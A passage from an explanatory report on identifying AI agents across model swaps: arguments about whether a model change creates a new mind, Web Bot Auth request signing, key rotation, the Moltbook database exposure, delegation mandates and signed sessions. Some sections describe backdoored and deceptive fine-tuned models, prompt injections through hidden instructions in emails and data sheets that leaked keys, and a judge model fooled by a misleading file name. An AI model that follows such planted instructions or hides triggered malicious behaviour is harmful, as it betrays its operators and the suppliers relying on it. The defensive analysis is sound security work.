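Philosophers have also asked whether the supplier is still talking to the same mind when another model answers turn 7. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that a conversation served by several models involves several minds, one after another. They don't need to show that models are conscious, because the question arises even for people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

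Their argument starts from how a model uses earlier text. For every *token*, a word or piece of a word, the model computes sets of numbers at each of its layers and stores them in a cache. It consults the cache whenever it chooses the next token. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some of these cached states work like beliefs and intentions. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin cite, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet. A representation of the final word, "rabbit", was active before Claude had written any of the second line, and it shaped the words that led up to the rhyme.
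2. Cached states are usable only by the weights that produced them. A new model has to reread the transcript and build its own cache.
3. The new states use a different encoding and will often have different content. A model that took over partway through the line might aim for "habit" instead.
4. If a mind consists of such states, a change of model replaces nearly all of it at once, and for no reason that the mind itself had. It is more natural to call the result a second mind.

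A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin supports the importance of the cache. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine", and edited the cached states from the model's own earlier turns without changing the transcript. When asked ten times who it was, the edited model called itself a language model every time, while the unedited model always described itself as the ghost.

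The best objection to Beckmann and Butlin's view comes from a case they discuss. When a provider moves a conversation to another server running the same model, it usually discards the cache and rebuilds it there. Beckmann and Butlin allow that one mind may survive this, because the rebuilt states are almost identical. But then survival depends on how similar the new states are, and they accept that a different model could in principle recreate very similar ones. For example, they expect the topic of a conversation to carry over. Two successive versions of one model, or a model and its lower-precision copy, might be similar enough, but nobody has measured how similar the states must be. Beckmann and Butlin also concede that brain surgery could conceivably replace a human's mental states in the same way, and that it is debatable whether the person would survive.

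In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to identify the speaker with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, which can continue when the model changes. The argument that a new mind replaces the old one when the model changes is persuasive for a switch between very different models, but weaker for a routine update.

A new prompt might also create a new mind. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that one mind replaces another when a model settles into a radically different character, even if the weights stay the same. The manufacturer would still owe the supplier for the seals even if more than one mind had negotiated the price.

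### Which criterion suits which purpose

For liability, the supplier needs the accountable party to stay the same. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this *thin identity*, which links each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. They argue that thin identity will not be enough, because operators cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They therefore want the law to penalise AIs directly as well. That requires *thick identity*, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They compare the problem to a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty.

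Swapping models makes thick identity hard to apply. A fine imposed after turn 12 does not deter a model that was replaced at turn 6, unless its successor shares its goals. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans own and AIs run, and which can hold property and be sued. Penalties would fall on the corporation's assets, whichever models are running it, so even this proposal depends on an accountable party that outlasts the models. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the corporation would have to disclose its owners, and any change of owner would be publicly recorded.

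Reproducing a result requires identical components, conversation and settings. Even then, random word choice and small rounding differences can make the answers vary. Authorised succession is no use for reproducing results. Zhao and Zhao's agent kept its lineage when it moved from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, but the two models can't be expected to give the same answers.

Anyone relying on a safety evaluation also needs the agent's components to be identical to those evaluated, because small changes can have wide effects. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of a set of general questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Matching behaviour in everyday use is weak evidence that a changed agent is still safe, because a trigger word can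 bring out malicious behaviour in some fine-tuned models. An auditor who had seen only ordinary purchase orders would have no reason to suspect it.

Applied strictly, though, this rule would void an evaluation whenever a provider rounded the model's weights. A sensible compromise is to repeat the evaluation on the rounded model and, if the results match, add its hash to the approved list. This also relies on matching behaviour, but it uses tests designed to find dangerous behaviour.

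No single identifier can serve all three purposes if two agents share it exactly when they count as the same. After a routine model update, the identifier must stay the same for liability but change for reproducibility. A sale reverses both requirements. *The Pando Problem* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI systems to Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens with shared roots. Whether Pando includes a cutting planted elsewhere, or a foreign branch grafted onto a trunk, depends on why one is asking.

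The operator could hash the owner, key, weights and prompt together, and a matching hash would satisfy all three purposes. But when the hash changes, the supplier can't tell whether the manufacturer has sold its agent or corrected a typo in the prompt. Otsuka and colleagues describe a scheme with this weakness, in which any modification to the model invalidates the agent's identity. After each update, the operator would need another record to connect the new identity to the old one's debts and reputation.

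A signed record with a separate field for each part avoids the problem, although it is several identifiers in one document. The operator doesn't have to show every field to everyone. Flanagan warns that details exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services link the activities of the person behind it. For the pump order, the supplier needs to know who will pay. It also needs to know whether the system prompt has changed since turn 2, because it relied on the $20,000 cap when it skipped its credit check.

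## What an agent's signing key proves

The supplier knows the purchasing agent mainly through signed messages. What the signatures prove depends on what the manufacturer's software signs and on who or what the key represents. For example, the agent might send its turn 7 message, which contains the quantity and delivery address, by submitting the order form on the supplier's website and signing the submission with Web Bot Auth.

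### One signed web request

Programs send HTTP requests to websites. A request has a method (such as GET to read a page or POST to submit a form), a host, a path, headers and sometimes a body. In February 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published RFC 9421, HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that lets the sender choose which of these parts to sign. Web Bot Auth adds rules for automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies which parts such a visitor must sign and where it publishes its public key. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

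The manufacturer prepares in three steps:

1. It generates a keypair for the agent.
2. It puts the public key in a *key directory*, a file at a fixed path on its own domain: `https://agents.manufacturer.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. It hashes the public key with SHA-256. The result is the key's *thumbprint*, which tells the supplier which key in the directory to use.

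The agent's software sends this request at 10:00 UTC on December 1, 2026. Placeholders in angle brackets stand for long strings, and the line breaks inside `Signature-Input` are only for readability.

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<hash of the body>:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.manufacturer.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
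    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796119200;expires=1796119260;
    keyid="<thumbprint>";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:<signature>:

{"part": "pump seal", "quantity": 400, "deliver_to": "12 Dock Road"}
```

`Signature-Input` lists the *covered components*, the parts of the request that the signature protects. `@authority` is the host. The two times are in seconds and are one minute apart. The tag marks the signature as intended for Web Bot Auth, so the supplier can ignore signatures made with the same key for another purpose.

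The software writes the covered components out one per line and signs the resulting text, the *signature base*:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": supplier.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:<hash of the body>:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.manufacturer.example"
"@signature-params": <everything after "sig1=" in Signature-Input>
```

The supplier then does the following:

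1. It reads the three signature headers and checks the tag.
2. It fetches the key directory from the address in `Signature-Agent`, unless it has a recent copy, and picks the key whose thumbprint matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against it.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.
5. It hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.

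The last step is essential because the signature covers the header containing the hash, not the body itself. If someone changed the body but left the header alone, steps 1 to 4 would still succeed.

When the supplier can't reach the directory, Meunier and Major call the request unverified rather than invalid. The supplier can't conclude anything about the sender from the failure, because the sender's server may be down.

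The supplier also has to store each key with the address it came from. If it stored keys by thumbprint alone, a fraudster could publish a key at its own address and send one honest request, and the supplier would save that key. The fraudster's next request could name the manufacturer's directory. The supplier would find a saved key with the right thumbprint, accept the signature and credit the order to the manufacturer. It would never visit the manufacturer's directory, so the manufacturer could not detect the fraud or stop it by changing keys.

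### What the agent may leave unsigned

| Part | Status | What signing it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Host (`@authority`) or full address (`@target-uri`) | One of the two is required | Use of the signature at another website |
| Key directory's address | Required | A switch to another directory after signing |
| `created` and `expires` | Required | Use after the expiry time, which should be at most 24 hours away |
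| `keyid` and `tag` | Required | Confusion about which key signed, and for what purpose |
| Method | Optional | Turning a page visit into a form submission |
| Path and query | Optional | Use on another page of the same site |
| Body, through `Content-Digest` | Optional | A different order under the same signature |
| `nonce` | Optional | A repeat of the same request, if the supplier keeps track |

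If the manufacturer's software signed only the required parts of a request and not its body, anyone who saw the request could attach its signature to a different order. Encryption hides the request from network eavesdroppers, but many companies route their traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. Someone with access to the proxy could change 400 seals to 4,000 and change the delivery address, and the signature would still verify until it expired. In a dispute, the supplier could prove that the manufacturer's key had signed a request to the supplier's website at 10:00, but not that the manufacturer had ordered 4,000 seals.

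Meunier and Major made signing the request body optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring a hash of it would force every program to hold a whole request in memory before sending it. That is reasonable for a search crawler, but a supplier that takes orders should refuse requests without a signed `Content-Digest`. The supplier can ask for one because the draft lets websites request additional signed parts.

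For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) had OpenAI's browsing agent visit a test page and logged the request. The signature covered the host, method, path and directory address and was valid for an hour. The request had no body to sign. It included a nonce, but according to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, the company does not check nonces. It recommends short expiry times instead and says a minute is often enough. It also advises against signing the body if anything might alter it before it reaches Cloudflare.

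### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare began accepting Web Bot Auth signatures in July 2025, but the IETF working group did not adopt the draft until September 1, 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The group had hoped to submit a finished specification in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. At a meeting in Montreal, three participants asked the group to define the problem before it discussed solutions, according to minutes posted by the IETF (2025). One of them suggested that an existing method, in which both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates, would cost less.

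The example above follows the current draft but would fail Cloudflare's check. The draft requires a label, such as `sig1=`, before the address in `Signature-Agent`. As of late August, Cloudflare's documentation followed earlier versions, in which the field contains only the address, and Cloudflare rejects the labeled form.

OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work with a key it publishes at chatgpt.com. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as services that verify the signatures automatically for websites. Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well. Rijo reports that Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent payments on the same foundation.

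Websites can also check signatures themselves. The ticket seller SeatGeek wrote its own verifier for ChatGPT's requests and compared its output with Cloudflare's code to find errors. One pitfall was assuming a fixed order of components instead of reading the order from `Signature-Input`.

In most of these cases the key belongs to a large platform. Every user of ChatGPT's cloud browser appears to a website as chatgpt.com. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with one key, although Amazon plans to offer customers their own keys. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced the category "signed agents" for this arrangement, in which end users direct the agent and the platform signs. If the manufacturer ran its purchasing agent on such a platform, the supplier could not tell from the signature whether turn 7 came from the manufacturer or another of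 the platform's customers.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how intermediaries hide users from the websites they visit, a problem the company has begun to work on. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), a new Hashed User ID lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. With such an ID the supplier could distinguish two accounts, but the model behind either one could still change at any time.

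### What the key names in other schemes

The supplier might use a different scheme, especially if it takes orders through an interface for software instead of a website. The IETF group works only on websites for human readers and excludes agent-to-agent interfaces. The main alternatives attach keys to different things:

| Scheme | What the key or signature identifies | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
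| Web Bot Auth | A web address, which usually belongs to an operator or platform | Control of the domain |
| SPIFFE | A workload, meaning one running process | An issuer's checks on the process |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | A description of the agent | The word of whoever signed it |
| Hardware-held key | A key inside one device, which the operator assigns to an agent | The device does not release the key |

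SPIFFE is a standard for identifying programs inside and between company networks. The issuing software checks facts about a process, such as the account it runs under, before giving it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and related work the most mature way to authenticate agents, but here too the credential covers only what they call the container. If the process contained the model's weights and the issuer checked a hash of all its files, a new model would fail the check. But the purchasing agent's process probably contains only the code that calls a provider. That code can stay the same while the provider, or a setting the issuer doesn't check, changes the model.

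Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol originally from Google, lets agents find and talk to each other. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills and how to reach it, and the card's owner can sign it. The manufacturer might write in the card that its agent never orders more than $20,000 of goods. The signature would show that nobody had altered the card since it was signed, but not that the statement was true. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the signature protects only the card's integrity, and A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols.

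Hardware can tie a signing key to one device. Ordinarily an agent's key is a file that other programs on the same machine can read. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, cite a case from early 2026 in which the agent framework OpenClaw lost private keys in under five minutes after someone sent it an email with hidden instructions. In their design, a security chip or smart card generates the key and never releases it. The agent's software sends the chip a message and gets back a signature, so a thief who copies the machine's entire memory doesn't get the key. But the chip signs whatever arrives through an approved connection, and it can't detect which model wrote the message.

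### From a valid signature to a familiar agent

When the supplier sees a valid signature at turn 7, it may conclude that it is still dealing with the agent it knows. If "the agent it knows" means a particular model under a particular system prompt, that conclusion depends on four premises. Here, *runtime* means the software that runs the agent's loop.

1. A holder of the key signed this message.
2. Only this agent's runtime can use the key.
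3. The runtime signs only what the declared model wrote under the declared system prompt.
4. The declared model and prompt are the ones the supplier approved.

The conclusion follows if all four are true at turn 7, but if any is false, the supplier can't tell from the signature whether the conclusion is true.

A valid signature supports the claim that a key holder signed, because forging one is infeasible. But the supplier may have the wrong public key, since a fraudster can register a similar domain, publish a key there and sign valid requests. Meunier and Major warn that a web address does not establish that its owner is honest, or even "the same party everyone knows about". Someone could also resend an old message or change an unsigned body in transit. The supplier can address most of these problems itself by taking the directory's address from a contract, requiring a signed body, rejecting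 repeated nonces and testing its verifier against published examples.

Exclusive use of the key is harder to establish. Thieves can steal keys, operators can copy them, and platforms share them by design, as Amazon does with its service key. Meunier and Major recommend but don't require a separate key for each agent. Evidence for exclusive use could include separate keys, a certificate that the key is held in hardware, and a list of the programs allowed to call that hardware. Even then, an intruder who controls the machine might be able to request signatures without extracting the key. Sambrook and Sovio explicitly exclude a compromised operating system from their analysis.

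The premise about what the runtime signs is the weakest of the four, because a runtime can sign text from any model, or text that a person typed. With Web Bot Auth, the signing software may not deal with the model at all. Meunier and Major define an agent as a program that makes web requests, such as the browser Chromium, so their protocol would work equally well without a model. The manufacturer's assurance is some evidence for the premise, and its record of honouring past orders adds a little. Stronger evidence would have to come from a source other than the manufacturer, such as a provider that signs each answer together with the model's name and a hash of the prompt, or hardware attestation of the runtime's code.

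Web Bot Auth has no field for declaring an agent's model or prompt, so the supplier has no declared values to compare with the ones it approved. The draft allows additional signed headers, so the manufacturer could add one with a model ID and a prompt hash, and the supplier could then compare turn 7 with turn 2. The two companies would have to agree on what the header means. The web-agent company TinyFish makes the same point about headers that state an agent's purpose. A signature would make the purpose tamper-evident, but there is no common vocabulary for it.

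The supplier has also never read the prompt, so it could not tell from a matching hash whether the prompt ever contained the supposed $20,000 cap on orders. It would first need to read and approve the prompt, or rely on an auditor who had read it and signed its hash.

Which premise fails depends on who makes the swap at turn 7 and whether they declare it. If the manufacturer changes the model and updates its declaration, the supplier can see that the declared model is no longer the approved one. If an insider changes the prompt without updating the declaration, the runtime signs output from an undeclared prompt and the supplier sees nothing unusual. In both cases, a holder of the key signed, and only the agent's runtime used the key.

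A supplier that can put rough probabilities on the premises can also work out where better evidence would help most. If the premises have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, then

$$p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-3 \;\le\; P(\text{all four are true}) \;\le\; \min(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4)$$

Suppose the supplier is 99.9% sure that a key holder signed, 98% sure that only the runtime can use the key, 80% sure that the runtime signs only the declared agent's output, and 90% sure that it approved what was declared. The chance that all four are true is then between 67.9% and 80%. A stronger signature algorithm could raise the lower figure by at most 0.1 percentage points and would not affect the upper figure. Better evidence about the runtime could raise both figures.

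Even if all four premises are true, the manufacturer may not want the order, because hidden instructions in a data sheet could have taken over the approved agent. Sambrook and Sovio add several checks before the hardware key signs, to prevent such orders. When the operator knows the exact document in advance, the operator registers its hash before the agent reads anything from outside, and the software refuses to sign any other document. Otherwise, a second language model judges whether the request matches the user's instructions, and a person has to approve the request.

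In 144 trials with three models that were prone to follow hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without these checks and never with all of them. On its own, the judge model approved the wrong file in all 60 trials in which the attacker replaced `contract.txt` with a file named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. The manufacturer can't register the hash of an order that its purchasing agent hasn't negotiated yet, so the agent would depend on the human check.

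## Key mismatches and changes of operator

Suppose the signature on the purchasing agent's message at turn 7 fails the check against the public key the supplier has on record. This is a *key mismatch*. An impostor would cause one, but so would a manufacturer that replaced its key and forgot to tell the supplier.

The supplier can first check which key the sender claims to have used, which in Web Bot Auth appears in the `keyid` field. If it is the recorded key but the signature fails, someone changed the message in transit, one side's software has a bug, or the sender never had the key. If the key is unfamiliar but the signature verifies under it, the signed parts are intact and the supplier has to find out whose key it is.

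### Why a key may not match

| Cause | What happened | Check | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rotation | The manufacturer replaced its key on schedule | A statement, signed with the old key, that names the new one | The old key's holder chose the new key |
| Outdated directory | The supplier's copy of the key directory is older than the change | Fetch the directory again | The manufacturer's domain now publishes this key |
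| Restored backup | The manufacturer's server crashed and came back with a retired key | Look for the key on the list of retired and revoked keys, then call the manufacturer | The manufacturer's own server sent the message |
| New operator | The manufacturer sold the agent | A handover statement signed by both companies, and the buyer's entry in a company register | Who pays from now on |
| Impostor | Someone else signed with their own key | The checks above, then a call to the manufacturer | None; the supplier refuses the order |

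The call should go to a phone number in the contract, never to one in the message. The call matters most for a restored backup, because a thief who found an old disk would produce the same signatures as the manufacturer's own server.

A rotation statement needs only a few fields:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_{\text{old}},\ (\text{agent's name},\ H(pk_{\text{new}}),\ \text{start date},\ n)\big)$$

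Here $n$ counts the rotations so far, so nobody can pass off an earlier statement as the latest. The manufacturer should also sign the same fields with the new private key to show that it holds that key.

A thief who has copied the current key can sign a rotation statement that names their own key as the replacement, locking the manufacturer out. KERI, a system for managing keys, prevents this with *pre-rotation*. When the manufacturer creates a key, it also creates the next one, publishes only its hash and stores the key offline. A rotation counts only if the new key matches the published hash. The thief can still sign orders with the current key until the manufacturer replaces it.

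To stop those orders, the manufacturer asks its issuer to add the stolen key's certificate to a *revocation list*, a signed list of withdrawn certificates. The supplier probably checks a saved copy of the list, which may be out of date. If it refreshes the copy every four hours and a thief places a $20,000 order every ten minutes, it could accept 24 orders, worth $480,000 in total, after the revocation. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that oversees an international system of company identifiers, argues that designers should set this delay explicitly and decide who bears the losses during it. The supplier can check the list again before it ships the parts, but a business that sends money instantly can't make a second check before the money leaves.

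Revocation can also stop more agents than intended. Sharif points out that OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, revokes access for the whole registered client program, not for a single agent running inside it. A manufacturer with 50 agents behind one client would have to stop all 50 to stop one. Sharif proposes giving each running agent its own signed "passport", which ties its key to an issuer and a current status.

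Few organisations, even large ones, keep a register of their agents. Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### When the old key is gone

If a fire destroys the manufacturer's server and the only copy of its key, nobody can sign a rotation statement. The manufacturer's message, "we lost our key, here is the new one", then looks just like an impostor's.

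How the supplier can check the new key then depends on why it accepted the first one. If an issuer certified the first key, the issuer can repeat its checks and certify the new one. If the supplier accepted the first key it saw, it can only contact the manufacturer some other way. Either method can establish that the same company holds the new key, but not that the model and prompt are unchanged, which the old key did not show either.

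Earlier orders remain enforceable, because the supplier can still check their signatures with the old public key. It should refuse new messages signed with the old private key, since someone may have copied it before the fire. Until the manufacturer confirms the replacement, the supplier would be wise to ask for payment in advance.

### When the key matches but the operator has changed

The opposite case is harder to notice, because the supplier's check succeeds and nothing prompts it to ask questions.

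Sharif defines an agent's identity as non-transferable, so the buyer of an agent would need a new identity. But a buyer who gets the seller's key can sign with it as well as the seller could. The seller can't prove that it kept no copy, so a careful buyer rotates the key at once. The supplier then sees a key mismatch, which at least prompts it to ask who will pay.

**Account takeover.** If the agent runs on a platform that signs for it, a thief needs only the manufacturer's password to sign as the agent. Replacing the key would not help while the thief still controls the account. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, advises them to treat a valid login session only as evidence of account control. A service should ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible before doing it.

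An employee with permission to use the manufacturer's key can place a fraudulent order without stealing anything. The manufacturer could require a second employee to approve large orders, but the supplier can't tell from one signature whether a second employee approved the order.

A thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Loosemore recommends sending a receipt to the person the agent represents, and this could reveal a copy. If the supplier sends receipts to the manufacturer's accounts department instead of the agent, someone there can spot an order the manufacturer never placed.

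### The Moltbook exposure

For a time in early 2026, anyone on the internet could have taken over any agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes finding a database key in the code of Moltbook's website. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about which records each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set up those rules.

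The database held about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 1:00 the next morning. After the first fixes, Wiz found that it could still edit posts and changed a live one to prove it. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently discovered the same underlying flaw. Wiz does not report that criminals hijacked any agents. But closing the database would not have disabled tokens that someone had already copied, so Moltbook would have had to replace them.

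The tokens were shared secrets, like API keys. If agents had signed their posts with private keys stored on their owners' machines, a reader of the database would have found only public keys. But Wiz could also write to the database. An attacker with that access could have replaced the public key on record for KingMolt, one of the most popular agents. The attacker's posts would then have verified, and the real KingMolt's posts would have caused a key mismatch. A verifier that relies on someone else's list of keys should therefore consider that the list may be wrong.

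Signing keys would also not have shown how few people were behind the agents, because one owner can generate a million keypairs as easily as a million accounts. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each, and the platform couldn't tell whether an agent was an AI or a person running a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

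### Recording who authorised the agent

The operator can connect an agent's key to someone responsible for the agent by supplying a *delegation chain*, a series of signed statements in which each party passes some of its authority to the next. Each statement should specify who grants the authority, who receives it, what task it covers and when it expires.

GLEIF proposes to build such chains on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code for companies and other organisations. A signed version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI, already links a company to named people and their roles. It runs on KERI, as Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LEI*, explains. GLEIF would add an *Agent Mandate Credential*, which a person in one of those roles issues to an agent. For the pump order, the chain might look like this:

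| Who signs | What they sign | What the supplier learns |
|---|---|---|
| An issuer in the vLEI system | This key belongs to the company with this LEI | Which company it is dealing with |
| The manufacturer | This person is our head of purchasing | Who may act for the company |
| The head of purchasing | This agent may order pump parts, up to $20,000 per order, until December 31 | What the agent may do, and until when |
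| The agent's software | 400 seals to 12 Dock Road | Which order the agent's key approved |

The supplier checks all four signatures, makes sure that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the order with the mandate's limits. If the third signature is missing, the supplier can identify the company and the officer but has no evidence that either authorised this agent.

In the original session, the $20,000 cap was in a system prompt that the supplier hadn't seen. With a signed mandate, the supplier can refuse a $30,000 order whichever model wrote it, so a swap at turn 7 can't raise the limit. The swapped agent could still place one $20,000 order with each of five suppliers, because none of them sees the others' orders. GLEIF assigns checks like this to a separate *policy engine*, software that decides at the moment of payment whether to allow a transaction. The paper lists five possible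 operators for it, including the buyer's bank and the buyer.

The mandate is still a proposal. GLEIF has yet to define its exact format or a standard way for payment companies to check it, and has not decided whether an agent may pass its mandate to another agent. It also acknowledges that a mandate cannot show whether the running agent still has the configuration the officer approved. If a cloud company hosts the agent, that company may also hold the signing key, and a court or an attacker could target the cloud company instead of the manufacturer.

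Passing authority on raises a further difficulty. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange delivery. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, each step should only be able to narrow the authority it received. If step $i$ permits the set of actions $A_i$ until time $e_i$, then

$$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i \quad \text{and} \quad e_{i+1} \le e_i.$$

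An outsider often can't check this today and has to rely on the issuer's policy. The freight company must also judge a mandate from an organisation it may have no agreement with. A shared system like the vLEI would help with that, because both companies could trace the mandate to an issuer they recognise.

OAuth can already carry a list of the parties in a chain, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the earlier names on it are for information only. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) likewise points out that the recipient can read these names but has no independently signed evidence from earlier steps. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings in September, with more planned for October, on whether its old assumptions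 still work for agents. She cautions that discussing a draft does not make it a standard.

A second IETF effort concerns what happens after something goes wrong. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Three agents handled the booking, and the user can't tell which one made the mistake. The paper proposes that every party keep records of its own actions, with a shared identifier to link them. In its sample delegation record, one agent lets another send email for 29 minutes.

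They consider an agent's own log insufficient because its operator could have written anything in it. An independent service should therefore store the records and register important ones in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. They concede that this does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parties collude. Collusion is less likely between the manufacturer and the supplier in a disputed order because they have opposing interests.

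The IETF has been slow to take this up. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on the subject in May, and the IETF declined on July 6. The programme for its November meeting in San Francisco did include a session. The IETF's agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope of a possible working group and ruled out presentations of specific solutions.

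### Deriving an agent's weights from its key

A delegation chain leaves the key and the model separate, so either can change without the other. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, joins them by computing the model's weights $W$ from the signing key:

$$W = \mathrm{HKDF}(sk, \text{tag})$$

HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret into as many random-looking bytes as a program needs, and the tag is a label that goes into the calculation. Suzuki's agent runs on Solana, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The scheme works as follows:

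1. At the start, the agent publishes a hash of its weights, along with a *zero-knowledge proof* that they came from its key. Anyone can check the proof without learning the key.
2. At every later step, the agent proves that it computed its new state with weights matching the published hash, and signs the result.
3. The network rejects any step that fails these checks.

The agent ran for 2.36 days on Solana's development network, with two restarts and no rejected steps. When Suzuki substituted other weights, the network rejected them. Two agents with the same key stayed identical, while agents with different keys diverged.

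Anyone could therefore see that this agent's weights had been swapped. But the agent is a network of only 416 weights, which HKDF in effect picks at random and which are never trained. A useful language model gets its weights from training, so the manufacturer couldn't derive its purchasing agent's model from a key. Under this scheme, the manufacturer also couldn't rotate a stolen key without changing the weights, which by Suzuki's definition would make a different agent.

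Suzuki acknowledges that an operator who runs the agent on a single machine can still halt or seize it. The proof also does not establish who holds the key. A buyer or thief who obtained the key could produce the same weights and continue the same public history, and the blockchain would not show that the operator had changed.

### Accountability and the privacy of the person represented

A full delegation chain would give the head of purchasing's name to every company the agent deals with. A private person could reveal much more. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this. If the agent used one identifier with airlines, clinics and landlords, they could combine their records and work out the rest.

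Kühlewind and Birkholz recognise that their own proposal creates this risk, because the identifier that lets an auditor link records also lets services track a user. They suggest encrypting it so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. An operator could do the latter by keeping a secret $k$ and giving service $s$ the identifier

$$\mathrm{id}_s = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, s),$$

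where HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without $k$. The airline would recognise a returning customer, but it couldn't match that customer to the clinic's records by the identifier alone.

They also want public logs to contain hashes of conversations instead of the text. But a short message is easy to guess from its hash. A competitor who suspects that the manufacturer ordered seals could hash "100 seals", "200 seals" and so on until one matched, unless the manufacturer had added a long random number to the message before hashing it. Even then, the log would reveal when the exchange took place.

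Other proposals limit how much of the chain the recipient sees. Prasad and colleagues define separate formats for disclosing all or part of the chain. GLEIF points to proofs that can show a spending limit covers a purchase without revealing the limit. Such proofs would suit the manufacturer, which may not want the supplier to know how much its agent could have spent.

Someone still has to be able to identify the person behind an agent that commits fraud. GLEIF describes a planned feature of zERC20, a private payment system, that would let its operator give investigators a key to one account's entire history after a valid legal request, without needing the account holder's consent. This would make fraud easier to trace, since a fraudster who had the only key would refuse to hand it over. But every user would have to trust the operator not to read their history without a legal request, and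 a thief who broke into the operator's systems might be able to read it too.

A reasonable default is to tell everyone who the operator is and let only the operator know the name of the person the agent acts for. A shop that has already received payment rarely needs to know whose agent placed the order, and in a dispute it can pursue the operator. A pharmacy, however, has to know whose prescription it is filling. The pump supplier needs the manufacturer's name and proof that an authorised officer signed the mandate, but it would need the officer's name only if the manufacturer later denied the order.

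## Signed sessions and what breaks them

A signed mandate limits what the purchasing agent may order, and a signed request shows what it ordered, but neither preserves the negotiation that led to the order. If each of the agent's 12 messages carries only its own signature, the manufacturer could produce 11 of them in a later dispute and leave out the one in which the agent accepted a price of $9 per seal. All 11 signatures would verify, and a court could not detect the omission unless the supplier had kept its own copy.

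In a *signed session*, each signature depends on all the earlier messages, so a missing message shows.

### Building a signed session

At each turn $i$, the manufacturer's software writes a record:

$$r_i = (i,\ m_i,\ H(P_i),\ H(T_i),\ M_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

- $i$ is the turn number.
- $m_i$ is the agent's message, along with a copy of the supplier's previous reply.
- $H(P_i)$ is the hash, or *digest*, of the system prompt.
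- $H(T_i)$ is the digest of the list of tools.
- $M_i$ is the model that the software declares.
- $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the previous record.

The software then hashes the whole record and signs the result:

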